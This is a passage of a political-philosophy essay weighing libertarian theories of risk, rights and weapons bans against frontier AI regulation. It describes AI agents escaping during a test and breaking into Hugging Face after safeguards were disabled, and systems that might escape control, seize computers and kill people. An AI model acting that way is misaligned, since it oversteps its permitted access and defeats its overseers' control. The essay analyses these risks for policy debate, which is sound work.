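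Now suppose a billion people use an AI model and value it at $100 a year each. A ban would cost them $100 billion a year, so it would be justified only if an attack would kill more than 100,000 people. If one attack could kill five million, the register would still leave an average of 500,000 deaths a year, worth $5 trillion. Users would have to value the model at $5,000 a year each to offset that loss. These figures are invented, and Mill made no such calculation, but he did weigh how much a restriction would hinder lawful buyers against how much it would hinder criminals. His preference for the register depends on a single poisoner being able to do only modest harm.

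The register has other weaknesses when applied to AI. It won't deter an attacker who expects to die. If a customer downloads a model and passes on copies, the developer's records show only the first recipient. And if an agent escapes during a test, as OpenAI's did, there is no buyer to record.

This argument doesn't require banning a whole model if its developer can remove or lock away the dangerous ability. Mill objected to requiring a certificate "in all cases" because it would burden every lawful buyer, but requiring one only from laboratories that want help designing viruses would burden very few. Even Broughel would allow a similar restriction on pathogen software. A ban on the whole model is easier to defend if its developer can't separate the dangerous ability from the rest or can't keep control of the copies.

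### Grave harms and small probabilities

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to turn Mill's principle into something legislators could apply. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) explains that he counts something as a harm only if it both sets back a person's interests and violates that person's rights. In an earlier essay, *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, he stated the principle so that it also covered "the unreasonable risk of harm".

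Many ordinary laws depend on that addition. Driving through a red light is illegal, even though most people who do it hit nobody. Husak observes in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* that philosophers had made most of their progress on crimes that do harm every time someone commits them, and had said much less about the rest. A law against training an AI system without adequate security would be like the law against running red lights, since most violations would probably hurt no one.

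Feinberg argues in *Harm to Others* (1984) that the graver a possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state may prohibit the conduct that threatens it. A 1 per cent chance of killing a million people is a much stronger reason to interfere than a 1 per cent chance of killing one. A developer therefore can't demand that the state wait until catastrophe is more likely than not. Feinberg also argues that more valuable conduct can justify more risk.

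However, the rule would permit far too much interference if applied as an exact formula. Suppose the state may forbid blasting with dynamite when the chance of killing a passer-by exceeds 1 in 1,000. If the acceptable probability falls in strict proportion as the number of possible victims rises, the state could forbid anything with more than a 1 in 8 trillion chance of killing all eight billion people. Nobody can measure such a chance or rule it out. Officials could therefore stop almost any new research, and Broughel's complaint about Pascal's mugging would be fair.

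Feinberg rejected "spurious formulas" for weighing interests against one another and left the comparison to the legislator's "own fallible judgment". Anyone who applies his rule to AI must therefore decide how much the research is worth and which estimates of danger are sound enough to count. Feinberg conceded that once he had added all his supplementary rules, the harm principle lost "all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality".

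It also matters whose conduct does the harm. Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, distinguishes two rules. The first forbids criminalising harmless conduct, and the second forbids criminalising conduct when doing so prevents no harm. Suppose Meta releases a model safely, but a rival rushes out a dangerous one in response. Meta's release may be harmless in itself, although banning it might have prevented harm, so the first rule would protect it but the second might not. Tadros thinks both rules are partly right but neither is valid as it stands, and Duff and Marshall (2015) give both versions of the harm principle a limited role. A classical liberal has good reason to insist on the first rule as well as the second, because if a government may restrain anyone whose conduct might prompt someone else to do harm, it can restrain nearly everyone.

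### When every side claims harm

Harcourt (1999) argues in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* that the principle no longer limits the state in practice. In the 1960s, liberals used it to defend conduct that others merely thought immoral. Their opponents then began to make arguments about harm too. When fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted in 1998 to close their bars and liquor stores, the mayor spoke of home values and children rather than the immorality of drinking. New York's mayor defended arrests for graffiti by claiming that minor disorder leads to murder. In the drug debate, officials pointed to deaths from drugs, while reformers pointed to the harm caused by prohibition.

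Harcourt says the harm principle can't decide between two sides once both can point to some real harm, because it provides no way to compare harms. He was writing about vice, but the dispute over AI has reached the same stage. Soares and Yudkowsky warn that AI will kill everyone, while Broughel warns that regulation kills people by delaying useful inventions.

Harcourt considers the reply that people should examine claims of harm more strictly, as Broughel does when he demands empirical evidence of existential risk. Another reply is to blame the intervening criminal, as opponents of gun control do, and AI developers could say the same about customers who misuse their models. Harcourt answers that almost every activity does some harm, so the idea of harm alone can't exclude much. In his view, Mill and Feinberg kept the principle within bounds only by relying on other values, such as human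 self-development for Mill and respect for persons for Feinberg. Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, goes further and would retire the principle because it gives advocates an unearned rhetorical advantage.

Harcourt is right that the harm principle can't settle how much AI risk to allow, but it does rule out some AI laws. Without comparing amounts of harm, a classical liberal who follows Mill can reject a law that protects translators from competition, or one that stops adults from spending too much time with a chatbot.

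The principle also treats deaths caused by AI differently from deaths caused by delaying it. If a developer's system kills people, the developer has harmed them. If a safety law delays a cure and people die waiting for it, a legislator should count their deaths against the law when he asks whether interference would promote the general welfare. But those deaths don't give the developer a right to endanger others, any more than a surgeon hurrying to an operation has a right to drive through a crowd. The idea of harm alone doesn't justify this distinction, so a liberal also needs something like Feinberg's requirement that the harm violate the victim's rights.

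## When imposing a risk violates someone's rights

If an AI system kills people, its developer may well have violated their rights. It is less clear whether merely imposing the risk violates anyone's rights, and a liberal who argues from rights needs to settle that before supporting any move to stop the developer. Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that risk poses "serious problems for a natural-rights position". He called an act that intrudes on someone's body or property without consent a *boundary crossing*, and had to decide how to treat acts that only might cross a boundary.

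Libertarians were debating imposed risks long before frontier AI. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982), an article in the Cato Institute's journal, concerns nuclear reactors, dams and laboratories that hold virulent organisms. The people who run these facilities don't intend to harm anyone, and neither do AI developers, so the usual rules about attackers don't fit either group.

### A penny's worth of risk

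On pages 74 and 75, Nozick looks for the smallest chance of harm that violates a person's rights. A single cut-off for all harms would be crude, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is far worse than the same chance of a bruise. He therefore considers a limit on expected harm.

But Nozick found it difficult to imagine a principled way to set the limit. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so it has no minimum for harms that are certain. If the limit for risks is also a penny of expected harm, and a life is worth $10 million, then anything with more than a one in a billion chance of killing you would violate your rights, including much ordinary driving. If the limit is higher, people would be allowed to impose risks with greater expected harm than some thefts the tradition forbids.

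He suggests in a footnote that it may be a mistake to look for a threshold probability, since every point except zero and one will seem arbitrary. A better theory might sort risky acts by some other feature, but he knows of no satisfactory theory of this kind. Feinberg could leave the matter to a legislator's judgment, but that is harder to justify for someone who thinks rights exist partly to limit what legislators may do.

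### Why the limit can't be zero

A strict libertarian might forbid every risk that the people in danger have not consented to. This would rule out frontier AI, but also nearly every other activity.

*Locke, Stock, and Peril* (Railton 1985) observes that people associate Lockean natural rights with laissez-faire, but that these rights "present a different face" when applied to pollution. *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (Sobel 2012) builds on Railton's work to criticize the view that each person owns his body and that this ownership protects him powerfully against any intrusion, large or small.

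Sobel imagines a pollutant that comes from driving, flying, mowing lawns and making toasters, and that only makes people's skin itch once a year. Under a libertarian theory in which the size of a harm makes no difference to the strength of the right against it, causing the itch needs as much justification as taking someone's spare kidney. Because a great many people would itch, the theory would shut down much of the world's industry and transport, and perhaps forbid most uses of fire, leaving people free to do very little. Treating small risks the same way leads to the same result, because a plane slightly endangers everyone beneath it.

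Libertarians can't oppose an AI project merely because it has some chance of killing someone who never agreed to the risk, since flying a plane does too. They have to explain why the AI project's risk is worse, or accept a rule that allows both on some condition.

### Forbid the act, pay the victims, or pay everyone at risk

Nozick considers three policies for a risky act: forbid it and punish anyone who does it, even if nobody gets hurt; allow it if the actor compensates those he actually harms; or allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. For AI, Yudkowsky wants a ban, Weil relies on compensation after an accident, and Soares would make developers pay everyone in advance.

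Payments to victims are much easier to organise, but they come too late for someone who has died. Nozick points out that a person could sell his claim while alive. If his estate would receive $10 million and his chance of death is 1 in 100,000, a company might pay him up to $100 for the right to collect. If everyone receives a small payment for bearing the risk, they can also pool the money to compensate the eventual victims.

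Neither arrangement works for extinction, because nobody would survive to collect the money. The remaining options are to prohibit the risky activity or to pay people in advance, with money they would have to be free to keep and spend.

Nozick also discusses a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which people accept normal risks from one another in exchange for the freedom to impose them. Drivers endanger each other about equally, so none has to compensate the others. Frontier AI doesn't fit this bargain, because a few companies may endanger everyone while almost nobody can endanger them to the same degree.

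Sobel calls the policy of acting without consent and then paying "cross and compensate", and thinks it has real attractions for a libertarian. It allows people to pollute a little in return for a small payment, and it sacrifices nobody, because the payment must leave each person no worse off in his own opinion. But the policy makes rights less like limits on what others may do and more like prices for doing it.

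Nozick wanted to allow cross and compensate only in some cases, partly because an actor who pays only the lowest acceptable sum keeps all the gain from the exchange. Sobel replies that the actor could pay more, and concludes that Nozick should have accepted the policy in every case or given it up. But even a policy that applied in every case would forbid an act if the actor couldn't pay enough. Like Soares's payment scheme, it could therefore amount to a ban on very dangerous AI.

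### The epileptic driver and the Russian roulette player

On page 78, Nozick discusses the judgment-proof actor, who can't pay for the harm he may cause. Soares thinks society should treat such an actor's conduct as theft. Nozick is less sure, because so many acts increase the risk to others that a society which forbade all the uninsured ones would hardly be free. But he also wonders why some people should bear the costs of other people's freedom.

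Robert Nozick would let people forbid certain risky acts if they compensate the person they stop. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone. The people who would be safer with him off the road may forbid him to drive, but they must make up for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. If the extra safety is worth less to them than the taxis cost, they will not pay, and he will keep driving.

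Nozick thinks no compensation is owed to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on other people, or to a manufacturer forbidden to use an efficient new process that endangers his neighbours. An epileptic who is forbidden to drive is owed compensation, because almost everyone drives and the ban puts him at a disadvantage. The manufacturer loses only his most profitable option and can earn a living in other ways. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, points out that Nozick admits he has no theory of disadvantage, although his case for the state depends on one. Handfield infers that the standard must be fairly objective. For example, someone who loves hunting down criminals himself gets only ordinary police protection in return for giving it up.

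An AI developer resembles the manufacturer. Very few companies train frontier systems, and OpenAI could sell safer software instead. So if the public may forbid a dangerous training run, it doesn't owe the company its lost profits. A biologist might have a better claim to compensation. If the law kept her from using an AI model because it could help her make a pathogen, while all her colleagues used it, she would be in much the same position as the epileptic.

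Nozick also considers companies that might start dangerous projects in the hope that someone will pay them to stop. He compares such payments to blackmail and protection money, because the buyer ends up no better off than if the seller had left him alone. A company that planned a project only to be paid for dropping it would be owed nothing. A sincere developer could claim at most compensation for the disadvantage of having to stop, not the highest price that frightened people would pay.

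### Dangers that need no further decision

Nozick comes closest to finding his missing feature on pages 126 to 129, in a discussion of war. A country may defend itself against a neighbour that is about to attack, but may not attack one just because that neighbour is growing stronger and might invade one day.

Nozick shows that the higher chance of attack in the first situation can't fully explain the difference. Suppose neutral experts see a 5 per cent chance that the growing neighbour will attack within ten years. Suppose instead that the neighbour has started the countdown on a new device that has a 5 per cent chance of conquering the country and will otherwise do nothing. The country may strike at the device but not at the growing army, even though the odds are the same. Nozick would allow self-defence even against a roulette wheel with a 2.5 per cent chance of inflicting the damage of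 war.

Once the neighbour has committed itself to the device, the harm can follow without any further choice, whereas the army does no harm unless the neighbour later makes a wrong decision, which it may never do. From this difference, Nozick concludes that people may prohibit an act that is dangerous enough in itself or is a planned step towards a wrong, but not one that would be harmless without a further wrong decision, even if the act makes that decision more likely.

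The principle still requires a "high enough" probability of harm, so it doesn't specify how probable harm must be before dangers like the device may be prohibited. But it rules out prohibiting some acts, however probable the harm. Nozick applies it even when waiting will leave the threatened side too weak to resist. The other side may continue if it has decent reasons for what it is doing and has not committed itself to attack.

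### Loss of control and misuse

Losing control of an AI system resembles Nozick's example of a device that might harm people once someone has started it. Suppose a company starts training a system that might escape, take over other computers and kill people. The company doesn't want this to happen, but it could happen without the company making another decision. The system might turn out to be harmless, just as Nozick's device might fail to work, but in both cases someone has already created the danger. If the harm is likely enough, other people may justifiably stop the training run before anyone gets hurt.

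A developer might object that the AI system itself makes the further decision to kill. But Nozick asks whether the person under restraint still has a wrong choice to make, and this developer does not. The developer can't blame the system, just as someone who releases a tiger can't blame the tiger. Nozick also says restraint may be legitimate against people one can regard as "mechanisms now set into operation", incapable of deciding for themselves, which describes an AI system better than any person.

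Nozick's principle supports a ban on dangerous training runs much better than a ban on preparing for them, because buying chips or hiring researchers harms nobody unless the company later runs a dangerous system. For Nozick, stopping steps that are harmless in themselves wouldn't be justified even if people would be unable to resist a superintelligence once it exists, as supporters of an early halt often warn. The principle would also protect a company that some people suspect might use AI to seize power, unless it was already planning to do so.

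Misuse is a harder case. Nozick, like Mill, would let anyone stop a terrorist who asks a model to design a virus, but the developer plans no murder, and the model would cause no deaths if nobody misused it. Nozick's nearest example is someone who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems. His principle, as he first states it, protects the publisher because the robbers decide for themselves to rob. The same reasoning could protect a developer who lets anyone download a model that is good at breaking into computers, or a researcher who publishes a better training algorithm.

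However, Nozick deliberately left this question open. He needed the principle only for acts that become harmful through a later decision by the same person. He thought the clearest candidates for prohibition were acts whose only possible purpose is to help wrongdoers, and a general-purpose model has many other uses.

He did reject one defence developers might use, that the attacker's guilt leaves none for anyone else. He wrote that responsibility "is not a bucket" that empties as people take their shares. If two people murder a third, a court may give each the full sentence, and someone who persuades another to commit a crime may be guilty too. But this shows only that a developer could share the blame. The persuader wants the crime to happen, whereas developers usually try to prevent it.

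Nozick's distinction is harder to accept when a model has a large number of users. If a billion people use a model and one in 100 million would try to kill everyone in a city with it, there will be about ten attempts. The developer can be almost certain that somebody will make the wrong decision, much as an engineer can be certain that some parts in a large batch will fail. Nozick insisted that his distinction didn't depend on probability, so this near certainty would not by itself change his answer. A liberal who finds that answer hard to accept has a reason to doubt the distinction, at least when one wrong decision can kill so many people.

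Nozick's theory thus reverses Ball's emphasis, because it more clearly permits restraining developers to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse. Someone who accepted both Nozick's principle and Ball's estimates could still support state action to catch attackers and protect hospitals, but they would struggle to justify giving developers orders about misuse, the danger they would fear most.

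### Compensation for preventive restraint

Preventive restraint means limiting people's conduct because they might do harm in the future. Nozick's examples, on pages 142 to 146, include curfews, compulsory weekly visits to an official, gun control and the detention of people who seem likely to commit crimes. He doesn't think these measures are unjust merely because they come before the harm. Every legal system forbids private revenge, partly because avengers may punish the wrong person, so that ban is also preventive.

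But when the feared harm depends on a wrong decision that the person has not yet made, Nozick's earlier principle rules out restraining him. When restraint is permissible, the public must compensate him for the disadvantages it imposes. For people in preventive detention, Nozick imagines that this would require a fenced resort with hotels and recreational facilities. He uses the example to show supporters of detention what they would have to pay for, not to propose such resorts. He concludes that the two conditions together leave little, if any, room for legitimate preventive restraint.

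Nozick's compensation requirement leaves room for restraining AI companies. A company forbidden to train one kind of system can still do other business, so it might be owed little or no compensation. Nozick thought the public should perhaps pay for minor requirements even when those requirements cause no real disadvantage. On that view, taxpayers might reimburse developers for a compulsory security test.

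The public would owe more compensation if the law also restricted individuals. If officials banned a researcher from her field for ten years, she would lose the career she trained for, while most people kept theirs. The research ban that Soares and Yudkowsky propose could put many people in her position, and Nozick would require the public to compensate them even if the ban were otherwise justified.

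He adds that people might compete to be paid for accepting restraint if the aim is only to bring the total danger below some level. A government could ask several AI companies what each would charge to stop, and pay the cheapest. This would work if each company added only a little to the danger, but not if one remaining company could kill everyone.

### Libertarians who reject Nozick's exceptions

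Many libertarians think Nozick conceded too much. In 1977 the legal scholar Randy Barnett objected that people owe compensation for violating a right, but paying it doesn't make the violation permissible. Rothbard warned that once people may use force against merely risky activities, "the sky is the limit". He still wanted courts to stop polluters altogether, because he saw smoke on someone's property as an actual invasion rather than a mere risk.

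Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, renews this criticism. He distinguishes an armed robber trying to enter your home from a group of known robbers who meet for pizza. The meeting may make a robbery more likely, but only the robber at the door has begun an aggressive action, and you have a right of self-defence only against him. Warren doesn't think any threshold of probability can define aggression.

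By this test, a training run looks more like the pizza than the break-in, because nobody in the building is threatening anyone. But Warren concedes in a footnote that the test would not obviously justify laws against drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. If Yudkowsky is right, training a superintelligence would be the most dangerous science experiment in history, so it is especially unclear how Warren's theory applies to the case that matters most in the AI debate.

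Warren sets out a version of rights that could yield when a catastrophe is imminent, which might help justify intervention. In his example, Professor Evil builds a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Natural-rights theorists disagree about whether to make this exception, but Warren thinks it is permissible to kill a mad scientist to save the world. AI developers are not trying to destroy the world, though, and the catastrophe may be years away. An exception for imminent danger might allow people to stop Professor Evil only when his machine was nearly finished, and they may not know when a dangerous AI has reached that point.

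Warren also argues that small changes in the acceptable level of risk, or in what counts as fair compensation, greatly change what the state may do. He thinks this explains why Nozick called his old libertarian position "seriously inadequate" in 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead connects Nozick's apparent change of mind to his later work on the symbolic value of actions, which has little to do with risk. Nozick said in 2001 that reports of his departure from libertarianism were "much exaggerated".

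Warren's complaint about unknown risks is harder to answer. Nozick would let a protection agency, the forerunner of his state, forbid methods of private justice when it has too little information to judge their reliability. If officials could treat technology the same way, they could forbid any AI system whose developer had not shown it to be safe, and nobody yet knows how to show that for the most capable systems. A defender of Nozick could confine the rule to private justice, where the agency protects its clients from unreliable punishment. Warren acknowledges that the libertarian philosophers Eric Mack and Ralf Bader substantially agree with Nozick.

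### Rights that can give way

Both Warren and the strict libertarians whom Sobel criticises want rights that almost nothing can outweigh. McCarthy (1997), who is not defending libertarianism, argues in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, but that enough good can outweigh it. He compares this to taking a little medicine from an absent neighbour to save your life. You may take it, but you owe the neighbour compensation because the medicine is his.

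McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm. A Sunday drive with a one in a million chance of killing Jones, who lives near the road, needs only a small benefit to justify it. Exposing Jones to high levels of radiation would normally be wrong whatever the benefit. Many people would condemn someone who played Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chambered gun, even if the player enjoyed the game as much as the driver enjoyed the drive. McCarthy suggests they are reacting to the player's intentions. An AI developer who hopes to cure diseases has better intentions than the player, but good intentions would not excuse a large risk.

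A libertarian can object that this lets benefits to some people justify endangering others, a trade Nozick refused to make. In *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, Lercher (2007) offers a narrower right, against risks that people impose negligently, recklessly or intentionally. OpenAI had turned off safeguards before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it might have violated such a right even if nobody had been harmed. A careful developer might not violate it. But recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are justified.

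Any theory that considers each person's claim separately, as McCarthy's seems to, also has trouble with extinction. A one in a million chance that AI kills everyone burdens Jones no more than the Sunday drive does. Adding up the consequences gives 8,000 expected deaths among eight billion people, but on such a theory each person still has only a weak claim. This protects rights theorists from Pascal's mugging, because threatening more people with a tiny chance of disaster doesn't give any of them a strong claim. It also means that their case for stopping a developer depends on the chance being substantial. If it were 1 in 10, each person would have about as strong a claim as someone forced to play Russian roulette with a ten-chambered gun.

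## Whether a minimal state may ban private weapons of mass destruction, and whether AI is like them

Libertarians struggle to say how large a risk must be before anyone may stop it by force, but few would let a neighbour keep a nuclear bomb in his basement. Some think the kind of object the bomb is can justify a ban, without any estimate of the chance that it goes off. If they are right, the same reasoning might justify banning some AI systems even while experts disagree about the odds of disaster.

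### Rifles and hydrogen bombs

Rothbard made the best-known argument in a 1963 essay, part of which Mises Daily published as *A Libertarian Theory of War*. He begins with individual self-defense. If Smith steals from Jones, Jones may use force to stop him but may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to catch him. The people in the crowd have attacked nobody, and Jones's good reason for chasing Smith doesn't weaken their rights.

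Someone with a rifle can shoot a criminal without hitting anyone else. Rothbard argues that nobody can do this with a nuclear weapon, unless everyone in a vast area is a criminal. He names germ warfare among the other modern weapons of mass murder. Since any realistic use of nuclear weapons would kill innocent people, he thinks threatening to use them is also wrong, and he condemns their existence. He rejects the old reply that only the owner's intentions matter.

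Rothbard was writing mainly about governments, and he called nuclear disarmament the highest political good. His argument therefore doesn't allow a minimal state to ban private bombs and keep its own. Other libertarians have defended nuclear deterrence. *Dad's Nuke* (Farrell 2004) offers for debate a story by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge in which privately owned nuclear weapons protect a stateless society from invasion. The economist Bertrand Lemennicier argued that peace would spread as more countries acquired the bomb. Mises Wire's *Nuclear Weapons* replies that a government uses its bombs whenever it frightens people with them, just as a robber can use a gun without firing it.

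One of Farrell's readers applied similar reasoning to private owners. Most anarcho-capitalists would let people own pistols but not brandish them at strangers. The reader suggested, though he wasn't sure he accepted the argument, that anyone who owns a nuclear bomb is in effect brandishing it at everyone within the blast radius. Farrell objected that armies can aim small battlefield nuclear weapons. The reader answered that the argument applies only to weapons that nobody could ever use without killing bystanders.

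### The bomb in the basement

Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, developed this into a general test of whether an owner could use a weapon purely in defence. A bazooka passes because its owner can fire it at an attacker and hit only him. It need not be perfectly accurate, since no weapon is. A hydrogen bomb fails in a city, so merely keeping one there is an offence the law may prohibit. But it would pass in outer space, where someone might use it to destroy a meteor heading for Earth.

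They conclude that the law should limit people to less powerful weapons where they live closer together. If Jupiter had only 1,000 inhabitants, evenly spread out, each could legally keep an atom bomb in his basement. In a world as crowded as a packed telephone booth, the law might ban even knives.

Block and Block also consider a collector who wants a live hydrogen bomb in his city home as a work of art. They would let him have the casing but not the explosive. They would allow a nuclear power station because it isn't a weapon, even though an explosion there could also kill innocent people. They would allow aircraft, and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses, for the same reason. If the collector insists that his bomb isn't a weapon either, they answer that no reasonable person would agree, and that his neighbours' view of the danger counts for more than his.

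In *Property Rights and Gun Control*, Fegley and Dominiak (2021) object that this test replaces property rights with a measure of crowding. A busy nightclub may be as crowded as a telephone booth, but a libertarian would let its owner decide whether customers can bring pistols. Customers who dislike his rule can go elsewhere.

They also argue that possession can't violate anyone's rights, because only acts can do that and owning something is a status rather than an act. Acquiring a bomb is an act, but they say it doesn't justify force in self-defence because it isn't an imminent attack. They compare the owner to a sleeping husband who will very likely beat his wife again. They don't think she would be acting in self-defence if she killed him then.

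Fegley and Dominiak's last objection is that if the neighbours' fear makes owning a bomb an act of aggression, fear should also make owning a rifle an act of aggression. Their example is a neighbour called Karen, who believes that anyone with a semi-automatic rifle is a potential mass murderer. They would rather have weapons governed by agreements between neighbours, private communities with their own rules, and liability insurance.

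In *Rejoinder to Fegley and Dominiak on Property Rights and Gun Control*, Block (2023) still held that owning a nuclear weapon violates other people's rights in itself. He argued that a kidnapper who has locked his victim in a basement is merely "possessing" him, but is still committing a crime. He thought a bomb in a city basement was an imminent danger by any reasonable standard. He considered Karen's case different because a rifle's owner can aim it. He also argued that private communities would not solve the problem, since one of them might put its bomb a foot from its neighbour's border.

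In *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*, Fegley and Dominiak (2025) answered that Block had confused an act with its lasting effects. If keeping a victim locked up were an act, they argued, a kidnapper who died just after locking the door would go on kidnapping for years after his death. They also said Block needed to prove that a stored bomb is an imminent threat but had only assumed it.

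They may be right about what counts as an act, but that doesn't settle when people may use force. Anyone may break into the basement and free the victim while the kidnapper sleeps, because the victim is still losing his liberty. The bomb's neighbours have lost nothing yet, unless living in danger is itself a loss. So the dispute returns to the question that troubled Nozick, whether a risk can violate someone's rights before it does any harm. If it can't, the neighbours may have to wait until the owner reaches for the trigger before using force.

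Fegley and Dominiak also think it matters who arrived first. If a man settles on an empty planet with his bomb, people who later choose to live nearby have no right to make him give it up. They borrow the idea from Rothbard, who said an airport built on empty land gains the right to keep making noise. An AI developer could not use this defence against anyone alive today, because they were all here before its system was.

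### Bobby's trophy

The philosopher Christopher Freiman draws a different conclusion in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *A Dissenting View on Guns*. He imagines a scientist, Bobby, who builds a working atomic bomb in his garage and hangs it over the fireplace as a trophy. Bobby believes in non-aggression and doesn't plan to use the bomb on anyone. Freiman thinks other people should still be able to take it away, because the risk is too great.

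Yet three common arguments for gun rights would also justify letting Bobby keep the bomb. He could use it to defend his home if he had a shelter, he made it from materials he owned, and it would deter a tyrannical government at least as well as a pistol. Freiman adds a version in which Bobby defends himself by releasing a lethal airborne disease to which he is immune. Freiman concludes that rights can't settle the argument over gun control and that people should ask whether guns cause more harm than they prevent, but he takes no position on whether they do.

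Mises Wire's *How Property Rights — Properly Understood — Limit the Spread of WMDs* defends the Rothbardian view. If the bomb is as dangerous as Freiman says, Bobby imposes a risk on his neighbours by storing it, much as a new airport imposes noise on its neighbours. He could keep it only if he lived so far away that an accident would affect nobody else, or if he bought permission from everyone it might affect, which would probably cost far too much. A rifle owner needs no such permission, because he can store the rifle safely even with neighbours close by.

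This answers Freiman's claim that a defender of gun rights must also defend Bobby. But it treats a risk as a trespass, whereas Rothbard elsewhere refused to allow force against merely risky activities. It also depends on the bomb being much more dangerous than the rifle, which is partly the kind of factual question Freiman wanted people to ask. The requirement to buy permission resembles Soares's rule for AI developers, and like that rule, it would become a ban if anyone refused to sell.

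The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer takes a position between Freiman's and Rothbard's. In *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, he argues that a gun ban would be permissible only if the harms of private guns were at least several times greater than the benefits. The AI model in the comparison with Mill's poisons is worth $100 billion a year to its users. At $10 million a life, an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify banning the model if it caused more than 10,000 expected deaths a year. If the harm had to be five times the benefit, the threshold would be 50,000 deaths. The stricter rule would protect many useful but dangerous products, though it would hardly help Bobby.

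### Who compares AI to nuclear weapons

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared AI to nuclear weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson used this comparison against him in early 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over the military use of its models. Thompson argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have had a strong incentive to destroy the company (quoted in Gruber 2026). The economics writer Noah Smith agrees in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, because he thinks a state can't make laws or protect the public without a monopoly on force.

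a16z's *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, from a venture-capital firm, imagines a company called McBombalds that sells atom bombs with a kill switch. The company keeps its own arsenal, can disable the switch, and assures everyone that its executives are trustworthy. The essay says it isn't obvious how people should respond. Rothbard's answer would be simple: the company, its customers and the government should all give up their bombs.

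Thompson explains why a government would want control of powerful AI, but not why it would have a right to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bears more directly on private ownership, because it warns that rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe if AI systems capable of hacking and virology spread widely. Soares and Yudkowsky, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, mention chemical weapons as an example of a dangerous technology that governments have banned.

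### Aiming AI, and using it for other things

By Rothbard's reasoning, an AI agent is more like a rifle than a bomb because a hacker can direct it at a single bank, even though it might damage other computers too.

A person could use an AI they control to make a biological weapon that can't be aimed. In an example from Noahpinion, an angry teenager gets an AI agent to design a deadly virus and find a laboratory that will make it. The agent does exactly what he wants, but the virus will infect whoever it reaches. Rothbard's argument clearly rules out the virus. Whether it also rules out the agent depends on what else the agent can do.

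Superintelligence might be even harder to aim than a nuclear bomb, which an air force can at least drop on a chosen city. Soares and Yudkowsky say on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site that nobody is close to making a superintelligent AI follow its operators' intentions. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls for a ban on superintelligence as a technology that no one could control. Rothbard wrote that a rifle could be aimed "if the will be there", but the owner of a superintelligence that no one could control would be unable to aim it even if they wanted to.

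The best argument against the nuclear comparison is that people mostly use AI for peaceful purposes. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and that the most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is in weapons. AI has far more uses. According to Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months. AI also has purely defensive uses, such as finding weaknesses in one's own software, so a general model easily passes Block and Block's test.

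Noahpinion compares AI agents to cars, which people may own because the economy depends on them, even though a murderer can drive one into a crowd. The comparison supports leaving ordinary AI alone. It is weaker for a model that could help kill millions, because a murderer can kill far fewer people with a car.

### Owning, copying and losing control of AI

A live bomb in a basement might go off by accident, whereas an AI model stored on a disk does nothing until someone runs it. The model is more like a bomb stored away from its trigger, a case that Block and Block found difficult. If the trigger is an inch away, a sneeze might set off the bomb, and even if it is a mile away, a determined criminal could easily fetch it. Block and Block could not say how far was far enough and left that to the judgement of a reasonable man. But they thought it absurd to ban stockpiling copper, zinc and every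 other bomb ingredient. A libertarian might say the same about computer chips, though the specialised chips for training AI have fewer uses than copper.

Fegley and Dominiak's claim that possession isn't an act would protect someone who merely stores a dangerous model, but not a company that trains or runs one, since both are acts. Their requirement that an attack be imminent is a bigger obstacle to state intervention. OpenAI was running a test when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack anyone. If the state had to wait until an attack was imminent, it would probably have acted too late.

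AI models are also much easier to copy than bombs. Block and Block thought few people would keep nuclear bombs at home for use against meteors, because the rockets needed to deliver them would cost billions of dollars. They admitted that this might change if rockets became cheap. A trained AI model already costs very little to copy, and its developer can't recall the copies.

Building the most advanced systems is still expensive. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* argues that governments could verify a ban with methods like those used for nuclear weapons. But it warns that better algorithms and chips may soon make monitoring impossible and let terrorists build such systems. A reader commenting on Persuasion thought even this was naive, because superintelligence would depend on finding the right learning algorithm and might need no more equipment than today's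 models do. AI Frontiers also denies that AI depends on ingredients a government can stop other people from getting.

AI could also make other weapons easier to produce. *AI and Cheap Weapons* explains that even someone with free expert advice would need enrichment plants and heavy industry to make nuclear weapons. For biological weapons, the main obstacle is expertise, which AI may increasingly provide. A state that controlled only materials could therefore do more to prevent private nuclear weapons than private biological weapons.

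Some opponents of regulation welcome the spread of AI. Dean argues in *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* that armed citizens are the best protection against a gunman, and that widely available AI would similarly protect people against its misuse. He thinks nuclear safety instead depends on a few rational governments that fear retaliation. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* compares this kind of policy to giving 8.3 billion people "very big guns" and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad.

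Dean's argument is reasonable where defenders can act as quickly as attackers. If AI finds a weakness in a bank's software, for example, the bank can use AI to repair it. But a virus can spread around the world before anyone has made a vaccine, and law-abiding people can't undo that spread, however many of them own an AI model.

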